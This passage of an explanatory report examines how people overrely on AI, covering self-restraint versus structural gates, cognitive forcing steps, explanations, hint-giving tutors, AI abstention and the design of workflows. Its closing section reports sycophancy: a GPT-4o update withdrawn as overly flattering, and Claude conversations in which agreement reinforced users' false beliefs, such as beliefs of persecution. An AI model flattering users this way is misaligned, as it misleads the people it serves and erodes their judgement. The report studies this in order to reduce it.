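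The players knew that the button was bad for them. One told the researchers that using it wouldn't help in games against people. When asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of players with the button picked "no tips", the most popular answer (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). Like the students who asked for deadlines, many wanted someone to remove the option.

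Stronger players were no better protected than weaker ones. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial lost less, but still did worse than similar players without the button.

The trial is incomplete evidence against self-restraint. The groups differed only in the button, and nobody asked the players to set themselves a rule, such as three requests a game, and keep a tally. A deliberate rule might have worked better than what the trial tested, which was free access with knowledge of the risk, the way most people use AI. The trial also doesn't support a ban on AI. Glessmer points out that both groups improved more than club members who weren't in the study, so even the players with the button were better off than without the website.

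ThirdMind's *Stop Asking People to Try Harder* (2026), an essay by an AI system working with a human partner, argues for structural protection and calls personal rules "useless" because they draw on the same mental effort that relying on AI wears down. It cites Shen and Tamkin's study, in which some programmers let the assistant write their code even though they knew a quiz was coming. But others in the study asked for explanations instead, and they kept up with the programmers who had no AI. Self-restraint is unreliable, but the evidence doesn't show that it is useless.

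### Warnings and AI training

Training people to use AI is cheaper than rebuilding their tools, and few people object to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training, including practice in evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

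Doctors who saw only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The scores cover all six cases, but only three had flawed recommendations, so the loss on those three was probably larger. Flawed recommendations remained a serious problem even after 20 hours of training, though the trial can't show whether the training helped because it had no group of untrained doctors.

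Shorter courses may change people's stated views of AI more than how they use it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people act as a language model in training. Participants rated their AI literacy higher afterwards than a comparison group did (average scores of 55.2 and 51.4). Trust in AI fell in both groups, so that change can't be attributed to the exercise. Feeling more AI-literate could even do harm if it makes people feel less need to check AI's answers.

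Warnings look more promising when they are specific. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI worked through another six cases, three with planted errors. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they also saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

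This is good evidence that a warning can help without forcing anyone to do anything, but it doesn't show which part of the warning worked. The traffic light also gave doctors some information about which answers were right, so some may have deferred to the light instead of ChatGPT without thinking any harder. Patients would benefit either way, but only until the models behind the light made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

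A warning also leaves the user with the work of correcting the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Many tools let users accept an answer with one click but require them to fill in a form to change it. Making both equally easy is a structural change that people are unlikely to resent.

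### What structure costs

Forcing people to wait for AI can leave them worse off. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook before a test. Some had no AI, some had an AI tutor throughout, and some could use the tutor only after ten minutes of reading. Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without AI. Students who had to wait scored only 0.13 higher than those without AI, a difference that could be chance, although the researchers had predicted that the wait would help.

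The difference between the two groups with a tutor is uncertain, since one that large would appear about 7% of the time if the wait had no effect. But Fischer and colleagues saw a possible reason for it in how students used the tutor. Those with free access gradually worked it into their reading, while those who had waited sent a burst of long questions as soon as they could. The tutor also helped most among students who said they seldom procrastinated, which suggests that people with good self-restraint would lose the most from a lock. This lock only made students wait, though, and didn't require them to produce anything. They also couldn't leave early, so they had less reason to rush than they would at home.

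People can also get around structural protections. Two students in that experiment kept a study window open during the test even though supervisors were in the room, and Fischer and colleagues excluded them. The grants officer could enter a 5 and write "fine", or ask the chatbot on her phone for a reason to paste in. If she does this often, the gate is worse than having no gate, because the foundation's records will contain independent judgements that she never made. The foundation can occasionally compare her first scores with the applications, but that takes time too.

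The objection from paternalism is strongest when only the user is at risk. Requarth considered treating powerful AI like a controlled substance that institutions hand out, but found problems with that too. Schools and hospitals have their own priorities, and gatekeepers might have delayed or refused some valuable uses. He mentions a blind artist who has ChatGPT describe paintings to her, and a friend who used it to take a landlord to court. The objection is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else, such as the foundation's applicants, who never agreed to let a tired officer take a shortcut.

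Finally, someone has to adopt the structure and keep it despite daily complaints from the people it slows down. The people it protects may never know it exists. A director with a backlog of 200 applications can have the gate removed in an afternoon. Structure therefore still requires self-restraint, but only occasionally and from a few decision-makers, rather than from every user on every task. They can make hasty changes harder, for example by agreeing that any change to the gate takes effect two weeks after someone requests it, when the backlog may have gone.

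### How to choose

The choice depends on how often people keep a resolution and how much their tasks differ. Suppose the grants officer scores 100 applications a month. For 20 of them, forming her own view first is worth $50 more than the time it takes. For the other 80, which are routine, it is worth $4 less than the time it takes.

- **A gate on every application** is worth 20 × $50 − 80 × $4 = $680 a month.
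- **A resolution for the 20 that matter** is worth $1,000 if she always keeps it. It beats the gate if she keeps it more than 68% of the time.
- **A gate on only those 20** is worth $1,000 without relying on her resolution, but the foundation has to be able to pick them out in advance.

If she types a meaningless score to get past the general gate on six of the 20, the gate's value falls to $380, and her resolution is worth more if she keeps it over 38% of the time. The officer probably doesn't know how often she keeps her resolution. To find out, she can spend a month saving a dated note of her own score before she opens the assistant, then count how many of the important applications have one. The chess players used the button more over time, so she has reason to count again a few months later.

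When nobody can put a price on the errors, four features of the work can guide the choice.

| | Self-restraint may be enough | Structure is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Errors are cheap, reversible and fall on the user | Errors are costly or permanent, or fall on others |
| Frequency | The task is occasional and different each time | The same task comes up many times a day |
| Expertise | The user knows the subject and has shown that she catches errors | The user is learning, or nobody has tested her |
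| Visibility of errors | Mistakes show up quickly, like a formula that won't calculate | Mistakes stay hidden for months or for good |

The choice should depend most on how serious an error would be and how easily the user would notice it. If errors stay hidden, she can't learn that her resolution is failing. Frequent use can make self-restraint a habit, but it also means she will more often be working while tired, and it spreads the effort of building a structural safeguard over more uses.

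Expertise offers less protection than experts tend to assume. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The paper cautions against applying these figures to ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms. But even the most experienced group lost almost half its accuracy. Experts are better placed to say which cases need a gate, but they shouldn't assume they can do without one.

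The foundation might therefore put a gate on applications for more than $50,000, because a mistake there is expensive and a rejected applicant may never learn of it. For smaller grants, which it reviews again after a year, it could hide the assistant by default. When the officer uses AI to draft her own emails, her own rules are enough.

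## Making people think before they accept an answer

A gate like the foundation's may make a grants officer think or just type a score, depending partly on what it asks for and when the AI's answer appears. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes the user reason before accepting an AI's answer. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where a checklist or "diagnostic time-out" makes a doctor stop and consider alternatives.

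Many forcing steps aim to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose a property valuer working alone would value a house at $300,000, and an AI estimates $400,000. If she sees the AI's estimate first, she may start from it, adjust it a little, and stop before she reaches $300,000.

To measure the pull, researchers record the person's own answer before showing the AI's, and calculate

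weight of advice = (final answer − own answer) / (AI's answer − own answer).

If the valuer moves from $300,000 to $350,000, the weight is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an average weight of 0.51 among pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and found that the AI influenced them more under time pressure. A weight of 0.5 is a good strategy if the expert and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors. The harm comes from giving the AI's answer the same weight whether it is right or wrong.

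### Five ways to interrupt

| Step | What the valuer does | How it is meant to limit anchoring | How she can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Enters her own valuation, then sees the AI's and may revise hers | She has an independent figure to compare with the AI's | Type any number |
| Ask for it | Presses a button when she wants the AI's valuation | She starts thinking before she asks | Press the button immediately |
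| Wait | Sees the AI's valuation after 30 seconds | She forms a rough idea in the meantime | Look at her phone |
| Give a reason | Writes why she accepts $400,000 before she can submit it | She has to look for support, and may notice that there is none | Write "seems right" |
| Partial explanation | Sees $400,000 and some of the sales behind it, and works out the rest | She has to reconstruct part of the reasoning | Ignore the explanation |

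When people have to answer first, ask for the AI's figure or wait for it, they have time to think before they see it. Reasons and partial explanations come after people have seen the figure, so they can only reduce an anchoring effect that already exists. That is a disadvantage, because people can usually justify a number once they have it.

Only requiring people to press a button for the AI's answer seems to be weak protection against overreliance. In most of the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people had to request the answer, and they still almost stopped saying "I don't know". The chess players with a help button pressed it more as the weeks went on. Charging a little for each request, as in the logic-puzzle experiment, makes people ask less often.

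In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically said they worked out their own diagnosis before consulting a chatbot. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." But this relies on self-restraint, and interviews can't show how often they do it when they are busy.

### The meal experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the founding experiment on forcing steps, which make people think before they accept AI advice. They analysed results from 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice and was right about the ingredient for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, its advice left out the main source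 of carbohydrates, such as the rice on a plate of curry.

Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a note of how confident the AI was. Others faced one of three forcing steps: press a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then revise. A comparison group had no AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after a forcing step |
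|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right on meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing steps cut overreliance, the share of wrong advice people followed, from 64% to 48%, with no clear difference between them. But people given wrong advice still did much worse than people given none, and overall accuracy didn't improve. Since three-quarters of the advice was right, the averages imply that people followed about 72% of the right advice when they saw it at once and about 67% after a forcing step. Discrimination, the gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice, therefore rose from roughly 8 points to 19, but the extra errors they caught barely outweighed the extra good advice they rejected.

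If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, forcing steps would lower average accuracy once the AI was right on more than about four meals in five. That figure is rough because it rests on small differences between averages, but it is a reason to use forcing steps only where errors have serious consequences.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. On average, they trusted and liked them only slightly less, by amounts that could be due to chance. But people who trusted and liked their design more did worse when the AI was wrong, so a satisfaction survey could lead a firm to choose the less protective design.

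Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing steps most helped people high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the steps raised the share of meals for which this group chose both the right ingredient and the right replacement from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. For the ingredient alone, the two groups gained almost equally (21 and 17 percentage points). So forcing steps may widen the gap between people on harder decisions, but they also helped those who enjoy effortful thinking less.

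### When professionals answer first

The meal experiment tested members of the public on a task that few of them do for a living. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists on X-rays of 40 dogs. For each dog, the radiologists judged whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it.

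The AI's display made anchoring easy to detect because it put a red triangle beside any finding that the AI rated at least 60% likely. A finding rated 61% hardly differs from one rated 59%, so a large jump in diagnoses at that threshold is mostly due to the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it. Those who answered before seeing it reported 40% and 25%. The triangle had less influence on life-threatening findings, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

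However, the radiologists who answered first then hardly used the AI. They changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, and they rated the AI as less useful. They may have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's. Using the AI so little was a disadvantage, because it was more accurate than they were (94% compared with about 90%). On the findings that experts dispute least, those who answered first did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% compared with 96%). Differences this small in a group of 19 could be chance, but they illustrate the trade-off. Answering first protects people's own judgement, which helps only if they tend to be right where the AI is wrong.

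### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI assistants now show a plan before they write a long document. Readers can't give their own answer first in the usual sense, because a plan can't be reduced to a single number or label. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead tested forcing questions with 214 people, who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

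One group picked a step in the AI's plan and described the assumptions behind it. Another picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But neither group differed clearly from people who just clicked "Proceed", so the results don't show that either question is better than none. People rated the two questions together as the most helpful, although answering both didn't clearly reduce overreliance.

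A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the results harder to interpret. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work correctly, although it had done better than the control group in the raw results. The analysis also reverses the raw finding that people judged flawed plans less accurately than sound ones. A likely cause of these reversals is that the analysis coded right and wrong judgements the wrong way round. If so, people asked the assumptions question did judge more accurately than people asked no question, but only Ghosh and colleagues can confirm the coding error.

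Other trials are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. Some saw a permanent warning, some saw highlights on words for which the AI's confidence was low, and some got advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, they also became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

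Overreliance is harder to prevent in open-ended writing because there may be no wrong answer to catch. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) found that people who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts that resembled it more closely. They built an editor that shows writers this resemblance as they type. The four students who tried it became more aware of what they were reusing, but the sample was too small to show whether such an editor changes what people write.

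### Why explanations often fail

Showing people how an AI reached its answer may not stop them from accepting wrong answers, because they often don't check the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and form a general view of whether to trust it.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. Its five studies, with 731 people, found that explanations reduced overreliance only when using them to check the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. For example, if an AI explains that an invoice total is wrong because line 14 appears twice, an accountant can check that in seconds. If it explains that a borrower is risky because of "spending patterns", a loan analyst would have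 to redo most of the assessment to check it.

When an explanation makes errors easy to see, showing people all of it works better than hiding part of it to make them think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on such tasks, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

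Another problem is that many explanations describe the AI's reasoning without adding evidence about the case. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, some people got an explanation in words, alongside or instead of the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
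|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| With separate conclusions | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

The richer displays made people agree with the AI more often, but hardly changed their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Their decisions improved because the AI was right 75% of the time, more often than they were. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, the same displays would probably have made decisions worse.

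Across all four groups, people overrode 30.5% of the AI's advice. They rejected right advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one. People ended up right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied every answer. The website also made everyone spend at least 20 seconds on each car, with the AI's advice in view. Every group had this delay, so its effect is unknown, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent these errors.

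Pointing people to evidence may work better than giving them explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying more. This is only a correlation, and distrust may have led people to check the evidence. As one participant put it, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

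*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that forcing steps share this weakness, because they delay the recommendation but still explain only the machine's decision. It proposes tools that help people test their own hypotheses. The valuer could ask the tool for the evidence for and against $300,000, then for and against $400,000, and it would recommend neither figure. This is a promising way to avoid anchoring, but she would have to think of the right figures to test.

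### Is it enough to interrupt people?

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog, says she is disappointed by research on forcing steps. She wonders whether people were making deliberate decisions in the first place if interrupting them is enough to improve those decisions. She is wary of "small nudge, big effect" arguments because they hide the fact that people are thoughtless for different reasons and react differently to an interruption. She expects the harder problems to be the ones where people do reason, but from mistaken beliefs.

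Many people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were persuaded by the AI adviser's arguments, so a pause alone wouldn't have helped them much. They needed to learn of a fact the adviser had got wrong, or to have a reason to doubt its track record.

Hullman suggests using forcing steps as a baseline, because the effect of a plain interruption shows how much of the problem is inattention. A bank that wants to add explanations and confidence colours to its loan software should therefore test them against a version that only makes analysts stop and think. Otherwise it may credit an expensive display with an improvement that came from the interruption.

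### How forcing steps fail

The easiest way to defeat a forcing step is to enter a token first answer. The valuer types $300,000 for every house, sees the AI's figure and switches to it. Her first answers take a few seconds, cluster on round numbers and are rarely the ones she submits in the end. Speed alone is weak evidence that she isn't thinking, since an expert can value an ordinary flat quickly. It is stronger evidence if her first answers are less accurate than the valuations she made before she had the AI.

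Requiring people to give a reason fails when they paste in the same one each time. Software can count exact duplicates, but not reasons that a chatbot has reworded. A manager can read ten reasons and check whether each could apply unchanged to a different house. It helps to ask for a fact, such as the address of the sale that best supports the figure, instead of a justification, because the fact is harder to invent and quick to check.

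Overrides of good advice are harder to spot because they look like independent thinking. If overrides rise from 5% to 15% after a firm adds a step meant to make people think before they accept an answer, people may only have become more suspicious of the AI. The firm therefore has to check how many of the overridden answers were right.

People may also stop opening the tool, use a chatbot on their phones instead, or open the tool and ignore it, as the veterinary radiologists nearly did. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies have found that forcing steps can worsen automation bias, and that doctors can suffer from "alert fatigue". To limit these problems, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest steps only on the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

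### A workflow for reading scans

Suppose a hospital doctor checks CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but can be early cancers. Radiologists call an AI a concurrent reader if its marks appear with the scan, and a second reader if they appear after the doctor has read the scan. The hospital uses the AI as a second reader and sets up these steps.

1. The doctor reads the scan without AI and marks every nodule she would report. The software saves this reading so that she can't change it later.
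2. The AI's marks appear, and the software lists only the spots on which the two disagree.
3. For each of these spots, she looks at the image again, chooses an answer and records what she sees there, such as a blood vessel or a scar. She doesn't have to justify agreement.
4. If she is still unsure, a colleague looks at the spot without knowing which answer was the doctor's and which was the AI's.
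5. Each month, the hospital adds some old scans with known results to her list, including a few with planted AI errors. It tells doctors in advance that it does this, and no patient's care depends on these scans.

The colleague's check matters because the veterinary radiologists who answered first were less likely to want a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The old scans help find mistakes that the doctor and the AI both make, since those don't appear in the list of disagreements.

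The extra time is hard to predict. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order. But according to *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of lung-nodule studies, reading took less time when AI was a concurrent reader and more time when it was a second reader. Two of those studies compared the arrangements and found that doctors detected about 2 percentage points more of the nodules with AI as a second reader. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* also reports that concurrent reading is faster, but that performance is only slightly worse.

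Suppose the steps add 30 seconds per scan compared with showing the marks immediately, and the hospital reads 4,000 scans a year containing 1,000 nodules. Its doctors would spend about 33 more hours a year and find about 20 more nodules, or one for every 100 extra minutes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the additional nodules turn out to be dangerous. If doctors are too busy, the hospital could use the full procedure only for patients at high risk of cancer.

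Reading faster can make some errors more common and others less common. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the time radiologists spent on a mammogram by 38%, from 21 seconds to 13. They flagged fewer of the cancers (sensitivity fell by 7%) but raised fewer false alarms (specificity rose by 28%). The hospital should therefore record missed nodules and false alarms separately.

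After six months, the hospital examines 100 spots where the doctor's first reading differed from the AI's, and where later scans have shown which was right.

| Who was right at first | Spots | She ended with the AI's answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60 | 42 (70%) | 42 |
| The doctor | 40 | 6 (15%) | 34 |

She got 76 of the 100 right. She would have got 60 by always siding with the AI, 40 by never changing her mind, and about 50 by switching as often as she did, but at random. If she had revised only 5% of her answers, as the veterinary radiologists did, she could have got no more than 45.

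The hospital should watch both percentages in the table. If both approach 100%, she is probably giving in to the AI, and if both approach zero, she is ignoring it. It should also compare her first readings of the old scans with her results from before the hospital had the AI. If those readings have become faster and less accurate, she is leaving the search to the AI, even though the software still records that she went first.

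## Setting how the assistant answers

An employer or school can change how the AI answers, as well as how people work with it. The same model can give a full answer or a hint, state that it lacks the information to answer, or praise a weak idea. Much of this behaviour depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything. Organisations that build their own assistant on a model write these instructions. The rest depends on training, which the AI company controls.

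### A tutor that holds back the answer

In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in the best-known experiment on hints and answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised on set problems and then took an exam without help. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes to practise with books and notes, an ordinary chatbot, or an AI tutor.

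The chatbot and the tutor differed only in their system prompts. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and looked the same on screen. An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reprints the prompts. The chatbot's prompt contained the problem and instructions to help the pupil and do what the pupil asked. The tutor's prompt contained instructions never to give the full solution, to ask for the pupil's own work before helping, and to start with as little information as possible. It also included the correct solution and a list of likely mistakes, both written by teachers.

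One problem was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a pupil hadn't started, the tutor was to ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she thought the slope was 2 instead of 2/3, the tutor was to warn her that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
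| Ordinary chatbot | 42% (48% higher) | 27% (17% lower) |
| Tutor | 65% (127% higher) | 32% (no clear difference) |

*The scores with AI are the first group's average plus the estimated effect.*

The 17% loss among pupils with the chatbot is about 5 percentage points, and the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10. Pupils with the tutor avoided most or all of this loss but showed no clear gain. They scored more than twice as high in practice as those with books and notes, but an exam gain of more than about 2 points is unlikely. Pupils with the chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

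The contrast between 48% and 127% in practice scores is poor evidence for hints, because the tutor also had the correct solutions. When Bastani and colleagues asked the ordinary chatbot each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. This difference in accuracy explains the gap. On problems that the chatbot always got right, it raised practice scores by about 36 points, and the tutor raised them by about 34.

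Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils did worse on the exam because they had copied from the chatbot, and pupils did mostly just ask it for the answer. The chatbot's errors could also have caused the loss, but this is less likely. If pupils had learned its faulty methods, one would expect them to do worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems where its reasoning was faulty, and they did not clearly do so. The errors can't be ruled out, though, because on problems that the chatbot always got right, the estimated exam loss of 3.5 points could be due to chance.

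Today's models would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, which should raise pupils' practice scores with an ordinary chatbot but wouldn't give them any more practice. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis of many studies, found no clear difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, though the versions named, 3.5 and 4, are both old now.

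Other guided assistants have done better than the Turkish tutor. Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, used GPT-4 to run interactive homework sessions for high-school pupils learning English and reported gains in both engagement and learning. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that an AI mentor that wasn't allowed to supply answers could help disadvantaged pupils plan and monitor their own learning. One possible reason is that a pupil who gets stuck on homework may have nobody to ask, while the pupils in Turkey practised in class, straight after a teacher had worked through examples.

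### One question, three answers

Suppose a trainee bookkeeper asks an assistant, "This invoice is $540 including 20% sales tax. How much of it is tax?" The answer is $90, because the 20% applies to the price before tax, which is $540 ÷ 1.2 = $450. A tempting wrong answer is $108, which is 20% of $540.

| Style | The assistant's reply | Her time | What she is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | "$90." | 30 seconds | Nothing about the method |
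| Answer with working | "$90. The price before tax is $540 ÷ 1.2 = $450, and 20% of that is $90." | 1 minute | The method, if she reads the working |
| Hint | "Is the 20% a share of $540, or of the price before tax?" | 4 minutes | The method, because she has to find it and use it |

Suppose that after working from the hint, she can do later invoices herself in 15 seconds instead of spending 30 seconds asking. The hint takes her an extra 210 seconds now and saves 15 seconds each time, so she makes up the time after 14 more invoices. A bookkeeper might reach that number within a week. A shop owner who sees one such invoice a year should just take the answer. Knowing the method also helps the bookkeeper notice when a supplier has charged $108, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

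Showing the working is often the best compromise. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who got worked solutions to mathematics problems written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help, so seeing an answer doesn't always prevent learning. But the experiment didn't compare worked solutions with hints that hold back the answer.

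When the assistant shows its working, the bookkeeper can also check the answer. She can add $450 and $90 in a few seconds and see that they make $540. If she wants to learn the method, the assistant can then give her a second invoice, say for $360, and let her work out the tax ($60) before it says anything more.

### Saying "I don't know"

An assistant that always answers gives people no sign of where it is weak. Suppose an assistant would get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and its maker sets it to decline the 80 it is least sure of. It would have got 30 of those right. Someone who copies every answer now has 870 right out of 920 and has to answer the other 80 herself. If she gets more than 30 of them right, she ends up with more correct answers than before.

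Declining may also change how people treat the answers they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. People chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. The researchers told one group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and twice this group saw "No advice available" instead of advice. The other group got advice every time. In the last two decisions, both groups got advice, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

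| | AI always advised | AI had declined twice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else could be chance, but the difference between how the two groups reacted probably isn't. People's opinion of their own skill predicted how they reacted, but their actual accuracy didn't.

The refusals seem to have stopped confident people from losing interest in the advice. Before the first refusal, confident people whose own first answer was wrong accepted advice at similar rates in both groups, 61% in the group that would face refusals and 57% in the other. Afterwards, the rates were 67% and 41%. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident people because they have to weigh each recommendation against their own judgement. Those whose AI had declined did report less mental effort,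 but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

Whether more acceptance is good depends on the advice. All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results can't show whether confident people would also have accepted more errors. The AI's refusals were also random, so people couldn't use them to tell which decisions were hard. A real assistant that withheld its weakest answers would deserve more trust in the answers it gave. However, as with Jones and colleagues' adviser, a good record could also make its remaining errors more persuasive.

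An assistant can also express doubt when it answers. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance when people looked up facts. Such phrases help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If an assistant adds them to everything, people will learn to ignore them. An employer can test whether the phrases track errors by taking 200 answers that someone has checked for accuracy and comparing the error rates with and without an expression of doubt.

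### Flattery and a human voice

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for an AI's tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. Sycophancy makes surrender more tempting because people have less reason to look for flaws in a plan the AI has just praised. People often approve of replies that agree with them, so a model trained to win approval can learn to agree. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had made the model, in the company's words, "overly flattering or agreeable". Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

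*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this in ordinary use. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users a false picture of reality, and for ones in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Among severe cases, conversations that could give users a false picture of reality were the most common, at about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%).

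When Claude contributed to a false picture of reality, it did so most often through flattering agreement and rarely by making things up. In some conversations, it told users they were right to believe that others were persecuting them. In others, users asked what to write to a partner or relative and appeared to send Claude's words unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Including moderate cases, these problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1% of those about software development. So people most often hand over judgement on questions that their own values should decide, and where no test will show that the answer was wrong.

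In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users had visibly acted against their own values, often because they had come to regret it. It was still above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to which design protects people, as it is with forcing steps.

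These results have limits. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply. The AI classifiers sometimes made mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell whether anyone came to harm. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic. The study doesn't prove that flattery causes people to hand over judgement, since many users went looking for agreement and then built on it. Severe cases were rare, which counts against the more alarming accounts of chatbot use. Still, at 100 million conversations a day, the rate of severe reality distortion would mean about 76,000 cases daily.

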